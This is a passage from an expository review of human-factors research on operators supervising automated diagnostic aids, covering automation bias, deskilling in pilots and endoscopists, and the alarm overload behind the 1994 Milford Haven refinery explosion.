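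Buyers also have little information for comparing products. In T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions*, an expert from the Electric Power Research Institute, an electricity industry research body, says there are no standardised performance tests for fault location and restoration systems. The institute is developing test cases so that utilities can find weaknesses before they install the software. Without such tests, each company has to repeat much of the work itself, as the utility in the DISTRIBUTECH presentation did.

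Koch estimates that one wrong step in starting or stopping an offshore field can cost as much as a week of production, or require flying technicians hundreds of kilometres by helicopter. He also considers it risky for a process plant to use software that gives slightly different answers to the same question. Companies that use language models to handle faults, as OperAItor did in simulation, would have to deal with this variability.

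Apart from any legal limits on delegation, liability gives companies a reason to prefer software that only advises. If software closes the wrong valve by itself, the plant's owner, the vendor and the engineers who maintain the model may dispute who was responsible. If the software only recommends closing the valve and an operator agrees, responsibility is easier to assign to the operator and the plant. This arrangement protects the vendor, but it makes the plant safer only if the operator has enough time and knowledge to reject a bad recommendation.

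## Experiments with operators: working beside an automated diagnosis

When software recommends and a person decides, the person has to notice when the software is wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people do this by giving volunteers a simulated system to supervise and then making either the system or the software fail.

### Controlling and watching

The first experiments tested whether people notice a failure sooner when they control a system themselves or when they watch an autopilot control it. Two early studies found opposite results. In one, people who watched took two to five times as long to detect a change as people who controlled the system. In the other, a simulated landing, people detected more deviations, and detected them faster, on the axis they only watched.

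Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tried to resolve this with five students from a flight training course. Each used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. Now and then the program introduced a failure by changing how the cursor responded to the stick, and the student had six seconds to notice and pull a trigger. In other runs, an autopilot steered about as accurately as the student, who only watched for failures. Each student faced 30 failures in each condition.

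The students reacted faster when they were steering but missed more failures. On average they caught 48 percent of the failures while steering and 69 percent while watching, with similar rates of false alarms. When they also did a difficult second task, the figures fell to 35 and 52 percent. Wickens and Kessel still judged steering better overall, because their measure of accuracy differed only slightly between the two conditions and the gain in speed was large. Giving speed that much weight makes sense for an aircraft near the ground, but in a plant that takes 50 minutes to reach a limit, missing a failure matters much more than detecting it a second or two late.

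The same students had both steered and watched, so what they learned in one role could have helped them in the other. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens therefore repeated the experiment with 18 students in three separate groups. This time the students who steered were both faster and more accurate, and their advantage on a combined score was about five times as large as before.

After three days, the students who had steered switched to watching. They detected failures better than students who were watching for the first time without having steered, while a group that only ever watched did not improve over its second three days. Watching first gave little lasting help to students who later steered. Kessel and Wickens (1982) report the same one-way transfer in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*.

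Their explanation is that people who steer feel their own hand adapting to the changed response, which gives them a clue they cannot get from the screen. Someone supervising a refinery through a display has no such clue. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987), in *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection*, found the opposite in a decision-making task on a computer. Their nine participants detected identical errors better when the task ran automatically, and found the manual version more work. Controlling a system probably helps people detect failures when it gives them extra information, but hinders them when it mainly takes up their attention.

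### A simulated life-support system

Later experiments used a task closer to plant operation. The Cabin Air Management System (CAMS) simulates the equipment that keeps the air in a space capsule breathable. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a revised version, AutoCAMS 2.0. This version automatically regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until one of nine faults occurs, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor.

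An alarm then sounds, and the participant must identify the fault and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the participant controls the affected part by hand. A wrong choice leaves the fault in place. The tank levels, flows and trend graphs that reveal the cause are hidden, and clicking on one shows it for ten seconds, so the program can record which readings a participant checked before choosing a repair. Participants must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a signal that appears at random, which keeps them about as busy as an operator with several duties.

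In 2002, Lorenz et al. used CAMS to compare three degrees of automation in a model-based diagnostic program. At the lowest degree, the program provided a computerised guide to finding faults. At the middle degree, it diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery, and at the highest, it carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. The program made diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced the operators' workload.

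The automated help failed completely in a tenth of the trials. Operators with the middle degree of automation then slowed down more than those with the most, although Lorenz et al. had expected those with the most to cope worst. Records of what the operators had looked at suggested that those who did not have to carry out the recovery had used the free time to examine the fault, and so understood it better.

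Manzey and colleagues point out two problems with this result. Operators improved considerably with practice during the experiment, which makes the conditions hard to compare. The program with the veto also waited for a fixed time before acting, so operators using it could not speed up the repair by skipping the check, and looking at the readings was the best use of the wait.

### Three aids and one wrong diagnosis

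In their own first experiment, Manzey and colleagues removed the fixed wait. They trained 56 engineering students for half a day and divided them into four groups of 14. One group never had an aid. The second group's aid gave only a diagnosis, and the third group's also listed the necessary actions. The fourth group's aid also carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. This fourth arrangement was still assistance, unlike the one in the earlier study, where operators had a veto and control was therefore delegated to the automation.

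The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, each with six ordinary faults. All the students worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and three groups had their aids in the middle three. The aids correctly diagnosed all 18 ordinary faults in those blocks, but misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block. The students knew that the aid was not perfect and had been told to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

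| What the aid did | Time to the correct repair order | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28 seconds | 143 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 29 seconds | 138 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, recommendation and execution | 21 seconds | 103 seconds | 5 of 14 |

When the aid was correct, operators diagnosed nearly all faults correctly, compared with 91 percent in the group without an aid. Operators issued repair orders fastest with the aid that did the most, although all the aids gave the same diagnosis. Users of that aid also spent less time checking the diagnosis. They usually looked at the readings they needed, but for the most complex faults they tended to skip the last step, which was to intervene in the system and see how it responded.

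When the aids were wrong, 18 of 42 students (43 percent) followed them. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly among the three aids, but groups of 14 were unlikely to reveal a difference. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 36 percent from one of 50 percent would take about 200 people in each group.

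Even so, a fairly reliable aid would reduce total errors. Without help, students misdiagnosed about 9 percent of faults. If an aid is wrong 5 percent of the time and people accept 43 percent of its wrong diagnoses, they misdiagnose about 2 percent. The aid would have to be wrong in about a fifth of cases before it did more harm than good. These estimates assume that anyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis finds the right one, that people do not become more careful after the first mistake, and that all errors are equally serious. The symptom lists in OperAItor, the simulated acetone plant, put a wrong fault first in six of 20 scenarios, or 30 percent, well above that limit.

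### Looking without noticing

Researchers use the term complacency when people check a machine too little because they rely on it to work. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own assessment of the evidence. Manzey and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with the same task, between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, most of them without checking it properly.

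More worryingly, in the new experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, apparently because something did not fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

A second experiment tested whether participants took in the readings they checked. It gave 88 students the aid that also carried out repairs, and stopped the simulation as soon as they had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted it. Six of these had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other five had opened every necessary reading, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings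 contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. Only four of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis had similar gaps in memory.

This is a problem for plants that try to keep operators careful by making them open the relevant displays before they approve an action. Under such a rule, 11 of the 18 students in the first experiment would have counted as having done their job. Requiring operators to write down the readings, or to give their own diagnosis before seeing the software's, might work better, but neither experiment tested this.

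The second experiment tested the effect of experience with the aid. Half of the students had seen the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen a mistake. Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

One early mistake also reduced the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its earlier level. As their trust recovered, they kept opening about 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent among students who had seen no mistake. This suggests letting operators experience a wrong diagnosis in simulator training as well as warning them that one is possible, since every student had received the warning.

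### Tired operators

The same Berlin laboratory also tested whether tired people rely more on an aid. Thirty-two engineering students used AutoCAMS once during the day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had the one that also carried out repairs.

The tired students checked the aid more carefully. They spent an average of 23 seconds checking instead of 20, and opened 97 percent of the necessary readings instead of 92 percent. The aid made its one mistake in each student's second session, which half of them did at night. Seven of the 16 students who met the mistake during the day followed it, but only one of the 16 who met it at night did.

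The likely explanation is that the students knew they were tired and made an extra effort on the task they considered most important, which slowed their responses to the random signal. A student can probably make such an effort for one unusual night, but an operator who works nights regularly may not be able to. The results therefore don't show that tired operators are safer, especially as the night session also made one problem worse.

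### Return to manual control

The problem was the return to manual control, when a person has to take back the work the automation had been doing. Students who had used the aid that carried out repairs were much slower to identify faults at night than by day once the aid was gone. Those who had used the aid that only diagnosed faults did not have this extra difficulty at night.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues found a smaller effect in rested students. In the last block, when everyone worked by hand again, all the groups identified faults faster than in the first block, thanks to practice. Students whose aid had only diagnosed or recommended also got better at keeping the oxygen in range. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs got slightly worse at it, because they had gone two hours without practice in controlling the system. They could still diagnose faults, perhaps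 because they had continued to check the aid's diagnoses.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported similar results from an earlier experiment. Thirty people did a fast-changing control task, with the work divided between person and machine in many ways. Performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions, but people also recovered worst from automation failures in these arrangements. When the machine chose between options, people had less work and a better grasp of the situation.

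### The combined results of 18 experiments

The meta-analysis that Wickens and colleagues defend combined 18 experiments of this kind, including the two AutoCAMS studies with rested and tired students. It found a trade-off between better normal performance and worse performance after a failure. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The experiments measured such different things that the meta-analysis worked only with rankings. Within each experiment it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and treated two results as equal if they did not differ significantly. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which, apart from a correction for ties, is

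τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that every step towards more automation raised the measure, and −1 means that every step lowered it. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task, while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
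| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

All five results are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for the benefits is stronger than the evidence for the costs. If automation had no effect on performance after a failure, a result at least this negative would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. For situation awareness, the figure is 5 percent. Both figures count only effects in the predicted direction, and including equally large effects in the opposite direction would double them.

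Tau also shows how consistently one arrangement beat another, but not by how much. An aid that cuts diagnosis time from 30 seconds to 29 scores the same as one that cuts it to ten, provided both differences are statistically significant. The measure of situation awareness, meaning how well people know what the system is doing, also mixes answers to direct questions about the system's state with mistakes such as following wrong advice, which can have other causes.

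### Where the costs begin

The meta-analysis also concluded that the drawbacks of automation increase sharply when it goes from analysing information to selecting the action. Among the six experiments that compared aids on both sides of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. The suggested reason is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of what is happening. On this view, a program that displays "the valve is stuck" is fairly safe, but it becomes much riskier if it also displays "open the bypass".

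The evidence for this boundary is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both were AutoCAMS experiments from the same laboratory. In one of them, students whose aid recommended actions recovered as well as students whose aid only diagnosed, and the loss appeared only when the aid also carried out the actions. The other compared only diagnosis with full execution, so it cannot show whether recommending actions or carrying them out caused the loss. If anything, the two experiments suggest that performance suffers mainly when the aid carries out actions, as the 1999 experiment also suggested. Manzey and colleagues themselves suggest an aid that recommends actions as a reasonable compromise.

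Experiments in which the aid gives wrong advice support the boundary better. Manzey and colleagues describe a study of airline pilots who had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid identified the location of the ice, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, often despite feeling aircraft movements that contradicted the advice. Wrong advice hurt performance more when the aid also recommended a response.

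Losing manual skill and being led to the wrong action by an aid are separate problems, and a plant can reduce one while increasing the other. For example, an aid that recommends actions may leave an operator's manual skill intact but still lead the operator to take the wrong action.

### Licensed operators

Jamieson and Skraaning see little support for the lumberjack effect in the four experiments that did not use students as participants. In one, military personnel did a task outside their own field, and another used a futuristic task that only partly matched its participants' experience. That leaves the experiments with the pilots and with a group of air traffic controllers. More automation improved the pilots' performance while the automation worked, but made no detectable difference to the controllers on any measure, including performance after a failure.

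Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts grew out of long experience with realistic simulators. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists studies of automation in nuclear control rooms going back to 1997. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes the nuclear simulator experiment in which they did not find the lumberjack effect. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with the help of a computerised procedure system, which they used in four versions, from fully manual to highly automated. During the task, a valve failed to close.

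The crews' situation awareness even improved with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed, not the software, a distinction that is easy to blur. Jamieson and Skraaning listed what seems to be the same experiment under routine performance in an early table, but later treated it as a test of failure. Both descriptions make sense because the plant was failing while the software worked normally. This is the usual case for a plant owner, and the result is reassuring, but it does not show what the crews would have done if the software had wrongly told them the valve was closed.

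Wickens and colleagues also object to how the study measured situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which quantities were important at a given moment, but not whether they knew the current values. An operator can know that a valve's position is critical and still be wrong about whether it is open. The operators' own ratings also supported the lumberjack effect, since they felt less involved when more of the work was automated. The study may also have been too small to detect a moderate loss, with only eight crews in each condition.

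The student experiments tested faulty aids on beginners, and the nuclear experiment tested a working aid on experts, so neither shows how experts respond to a faulty aid. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe et al., falls between the two. It tested experts with three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation and reports that some laboratory results held up. Settling the question would require giving licensed crews in a full simulator a convincing but wrong diagnosis, and comparing aids that only diagnose with aids that also act.

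Designers have also tried to keep operators informed by making automation display more of what it is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped with the automation of individual components. A further experiment did not show the same benefit for automation that takes over the steps of a procedure, as the start-up and well sequences at Yggdrasil do.

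### From the laboratory to the control room

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, collects data from both novices and licensed operators because each source has its own weaknesses. Students can take part in large numbers, but they learn the system in a few hours. A professional knows the plant much better and might recognise at once that a diagnosis does not fit. The study of pilots suggests that expertise does not fully protect people from wrong advice, since the pilots followed advice that their own senses contradicted. The students also worked alone, while professionals work in crews, where a colleague may notice what one person misses.

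The sessions lasted hours, which is too short a time for skills that fade over months or years to decline noticeably. Operators use the same software for years, so Manzey and colleagues think their experiments may underestimate how hard it is to return to manual control.

AutoCAMS also produced faults extremely often, about one every seven minutes, a rate of more than 100 per 12-hour shift. Participants therefore expected faults and had recent practice in dealing with them. The aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. If a real aid gave one diagnosis a week and was wrong 1 percent of the time, an operator would see a wrong one about every two years. The students who had seen an early mistake stayed careful throughout the two-hour experiment, but that is little evidence of how often a plant would have to repeat such training.

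The laboratory task was easier than real work in one respect. Two to four readings were enough to check most of the aid's diagnoses, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid when it was wrong. In a real plant, different faults can produce the same readings, as the leaking tank and the faulty flow meter did. An operator can then check every instrument attentively, find nothing that contradicts a wrong diagnosis, and approve it.

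## Studies of skill: what operators lose when they no longer practise

In 1983, Bainbridge argued that people who work with automation for years lose skills they still need when it fails. Her paper contains little original data. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument on experienced pilots and doctors, but rarely on plant operators.

### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has five steps:

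1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is an arbitrary collection that includes watching the automation and taking over when it cannot cope.
2. Taking over requires skill, because the operator has to steady the process by hand and work out what is wrong with it.
3. People keep these skills only by using them.
4. Automation takes away the daily use.
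5. The operator is therefore out of practice when the takeover comes, just when the plant is behaving strangely and the work is harder than usual.

It follows that the most reliable automation, which gives people the least practice, may need the greatest investment in training.

Hand skill is the ability to judge how far and when to move a control. Suppose the level in the example tank is 10 cm too low. An experienced operator opens the inlet valve a little and closes it just before the level is right. An operator who is out of practice opens it too far and then overcorrects, so the level swings above and below the target. Bainbridge points out that this operator can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own valve movements.

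Operators need long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves to diagnose faults. The less they use this knowledge, the harder it is to recall, and Bainbridge doubts that they gain much of it from classroom teaching without practice.

Training cannot supply knowledge of the plant's current state in advance, and even a highly skilled operator lacks it after a few hours of not following the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If a leaking tank will reach its limit in 50 minutes, half an hour of catching up uses most of the available time.

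### Sixteen airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested hand-flying skill and reasoning separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Their 16 volunteers flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two said they still practised this even occasionally.

In a full flight simulator, the pilots flew part of the route on autopilot and part by hand. When they flew the arrival by hand with only basic instruments, they strayed off course in one of 48 cases, from the assigned speed in seven and from the assigned altitude in five. With the autopilot, the figures were zero, four and one. These differences were not statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues concluded that hand skills were rusty but mostly intact. That conclusion is a little too favourable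 for the hardest phase, in which pilots break off a landing and climb away, because they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of its two hand-flown versions.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that normally tracks the route and had the pilots navigate with radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no navigation error. The pilots had mostly failed to keep checking where they were and what came next, which the computer usually does for them.

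The researchers also disabled the warnings that announce instrument failures and introduced three faults. The table gives the number of pilots out of 16.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Result | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 12 left their altitude | 13 |
| One heading indicator was skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 left their heading | 9 |
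| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

The pilots nearly always detected the failures, even without the warnings, but they often diagnosed them late or not at all. At least nine pilots found the altimeter fault and still left their altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, as happened before the crash of Air France 447, half of the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times.

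About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than flying 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 percent when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their reasoning skills if they actively follow what the automation does. The correlations fit this, but they would also appear if some pilots were less attentive in everything they did.

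Nobody had tested these 16 pilots on the same tasks earlier in their careers, so the experiment measured their current skill, not how much they had lost. The evidence for a loss comes partly from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe. The researchers trained pilots to a known standard, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept their well-learned hand skills but had become considerably worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. Bainbridge's third step therefore seems right about reasoning but seems to overstate the loss of hand skill, at least in people who once mastered it.

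### A fuel leak behind failed automation

In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) gave ten crews of active Airbus A330 pilots a problem much like the leaking tank. The A330's fuel system normally runs automatically. On a simulated flight over the Atlantic, the automation failed while fuel leaked at 1.5 kg per second, and this failure made the leak hard to recognise. The researchers calculated how much fuel each crew would have had left on landing at the airport it chose.

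The best crew would have landed with about 4,500 kg of fuel, and the worst would have run out, 500 kg short. Successful crews tended to understand how fuel systems work in general and to compare several sources of information. Others kept resetting the computers, or followed checklists expecting these to eventually explain the problem. Neither rank nor experience directly accounted for the differences. All the pilots held the same qualification for the aircraft, so that qualification is weak evidence that a pilot can diagnose a fault the automation normally handles. But the experiment tested each crew only once, so the weaker crews may always have lacked this skill rather than lost it.

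Evidence from process plants is thinner. In the Chemical Processing podcast *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills*, a guest says that people in the industry had suspected for a decade or two that operators were losing skills to advanced process control, software that does much of the operating people used to do. Some companies switched it off for a week at a time, on gut feeling, to give operators practice. The guest recalls an operator's view that the software "makes good operators better and bad operators worse".

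*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined how automated procedures affect nuclear power operators while they use them. It does not show what happens to the operators' skill over years.

### Endoscopists in Poland

The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others.

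The researchers compared only examinations done without the software. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software, so the patients may have differed and the doctors may have been more rushed. For 37 percent of patients, the researchers did not know the reason for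 the examination. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops, as would be expected if their first three months had been unusually good and their rates then returned to normal.

Another figure from the same study strengthens these doubts. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. In a trial elsewhere, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. A similar rise here would have meant about 34 percent. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would be low both with and without the software. It is also possible that relying on the software made the doctors less careful even when it was on.

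Even if the software did cause the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because these doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when it was off. This would be a problem of attention, which can change within weeks, whereas Bainbridge's argument is about skills that fade from disuse.

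A control group separates the effect of the software from other changes:

effect = (change where the software arrived) − (change where it did not)

GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the US veterans' health service gave detection software to 42 randomly chosen facilities and used 97 without it as a comparison group. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent in the first group and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent in the second, so the effect was about 4.9 percentage points. The study measured how well doctors did with the software available. Switching it off afterwards at some of the 42 facilities would have tested for a loss of skill.

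### Later studies of endoscopists

Newer studies have not found the same decline, though none repeats the Polish design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

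| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the software was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower than before, with a margin of error from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. In Poland the odds fell by 31 percent. A lasting loss as large as Poland's therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but the software had not helped the experienced doctors there, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. The decline in Poland may disappear once the software is gone.

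*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection at one Japanese centre over three years in which half of the rooms had the software. However, an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the team included developers of the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

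### Operators who never did it by hand

Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand skill assumes thorough initial training. Bainbridge had raised the same concern about process plants. Former manual operators supervised the first automated plants, which were "riding on their skills", and later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

At the Yokkaichi distillation column, the first operators to supervise the learned controller had previously run the column by hand. If the plant replaces 5 percent of its operators each year, 40 percent of the operators will never have run the column by hand as part of their normal work ten years after the changeover, and 64 percent after twenty years. No study of the older operators would reveal this, because it is the newcomers who never acquired the skill.

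Medical evidence on beginners is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who first trained with detection software did better in later examinations than those who trained conventionally, but the study compared only six people. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, however, they were no better after its removal than before its introduction, even though they had gained well over a year of experience in the meantime. Without a similar group that trained unaided, nobody can tell whether the software had held them back. An editorial on the veterans' study, quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that the software could hide a trainee's lack of skill until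 the trainee has to work without it.

It is also easier to learn to find polyps with software than to learn to diagnose plant faults with it. A trainee endoscopist can immediately see the spot the software has marked, and sees adenomas every week. A new plant operator may wait years for a serious fault, and if a program diagnoses it correctly, the operator has little reason to work through the evidence.

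### Three remedies

Scheduled manual operation is the simplest remedy. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and the companies that switched off advanced process control for a week did much the same. The cost is moderate. If a controller saves $200,000 of steam a year, running by hand for one week every quarter gives up about $15,000 of it. Operators may welcome the practice, since Bainbridge knew of a plant where they switched to manual at night unless managers were present. In experiments by Kessel and Wickens, people who had steered later detected failures better, which also supports the approach. But the pilots' results suggest that hand skill needs practice least, and a quiet week on manual control gives operators few faults to diagnose.

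Simulator drills can provide faults for operators to practise on. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator was enough to teach a plant's basic behaviour, while fast and accurate reactions required a realistic one. Short refreshers slow forgetting in laboratory tasks. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared practice, testing and mental rehearsal among 240 people who had learned to run a simulated process. Such experiments last weeks and test procedures that people have just learned, so they are better evidence about remembering a start-up sequence than about diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

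Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline, yet they handled the three faults no better than the others. Although the group is small, Casner and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. Trainers cannot simulate an unknown fault, but they can use faults that are new to the trainee, and Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

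**Aids that make operators diagnose first** would give them practice on every real fault. The software would withhold its diagnosis until the operator had entered one, then show both. Budzyń and colleagues mention similar techniques, called cognitive forcing, as a subject for future research, but none of these studies measured whether they preserve skill over years. Just having operators copy down readings would probably not be enough, since Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

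Diagnosing first also takes time and effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer. A delay of a few minutes is acceptable when a plant has 50 minutes to respond, but not when it has 30 seconds. If an operator meets only two real faults a year, they also get only two chances to practise this way, so the plant would still need a simulator.

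### When a lost skill does not matter

Few drivers today could start a car with a hand crank, and they are no worse off. Jason Dominitz, who led the veterans' study, similarly says that drivers may come to depend on reversing cameras, but that the cameras may prevent more accidents than the dependence causes.

The endoscopy figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Suppose software raises detection by 4.9 percentage points when it is on, as in the veterans' study, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, taking the Polish result at face value. Doctors would find adenomas in more patients overall if the software was on for more than 55 percent of examinations. Hospitals that always have it on would have little reason to worry about the lost skill.

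This reasoning works because the software's absence is unrelated to how difficult the patient is. In a plant, the two are often related, because a diagnostic program is most likely to fail when something happens that its model does not include, and people also find such faults hard to diagnose. An average over all hours of operation hides this, because the few hours without useful software may determine whether anyone gets hurt.

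Bainbridge accepts that some takeovers should not depend on people. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. It should also respond automatically to failures that develop within seconds. In both cases operators can safely lose the skill of taking over by hand. She says that nobody should build a process if such fast failures would have unacceptable consequences and no reliable automatic response exists.

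An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, and stopping some plants is costly or dangerous, so someone still has to understand the fault. Operators also need this skill wherever software only advises, even if the software never breaks down, because an operator who can no longer diagnose a fault has no independent basis for rejecting a wrong recommendation. A company that keeps a person in charge of the decision therefore has to keep paying for that person's practice, even in years when the software makes no mistakes.

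## Accident investigations: when people or machines misread a fault

Accident investigators study faults that nobody planned, unlike researchers who test operators on faults they have chosen. Investigators' reports draw on flight recorders, telephone transcripts and damaged equipment, and can trace a misreading almost second by second in a working system run by professionals. Four accidents between 1994 and 2009 illustrate four ways this can happen: operators had too many alarms, operators had no alarms, software acted on false readings, and software returned control to a crew in the middle of a fault.

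### Milford Haven, 1994: too many alarms

On July 24, 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disrupted much of the plant. The staff shut down most units but kept the catalytic cracker running, which turns heavy oil into lighter products. An outlet valve on one of its columns was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the column but could not leave, so it eventually spilled into the flare system, which normally carries gas to a burner. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded at 1:23 p.m. and injured 26 people.

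In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is 25 times as many as a person can respond to, and close to the peak rate at the Ohio refinery 28 years later. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds that the control-room displays gave no proper overview of the process. It also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when the staff should have shut it down.

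The fault was large enough for a simple model to detect. If the example tank's outlet valve were shut while the display showed it open, the valve equation would predict an outflow of 0.10 m³/min and the meter would read zero. A residual as large as the entire predicted flow could not be noise. The operators could have made the same comparison, but they would have had to collect readings from separate screens while new alarms kept arriving. A diagnostic program would have needed a way to make its message stand out from the 275 alarms.

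The operators could have made the plant safe without a diagnosis, because shutting down the unit would have stopped the inflow whichever part had failed. The investigators recommended clear guidance on when to shut down, displays that summarise how much material enters and leaves the process, and limiting alarms to a number that an operator can monitor. Limiting alarms in this way later became a central aim of alarm standards.

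### The 2003 blackout: no alarms

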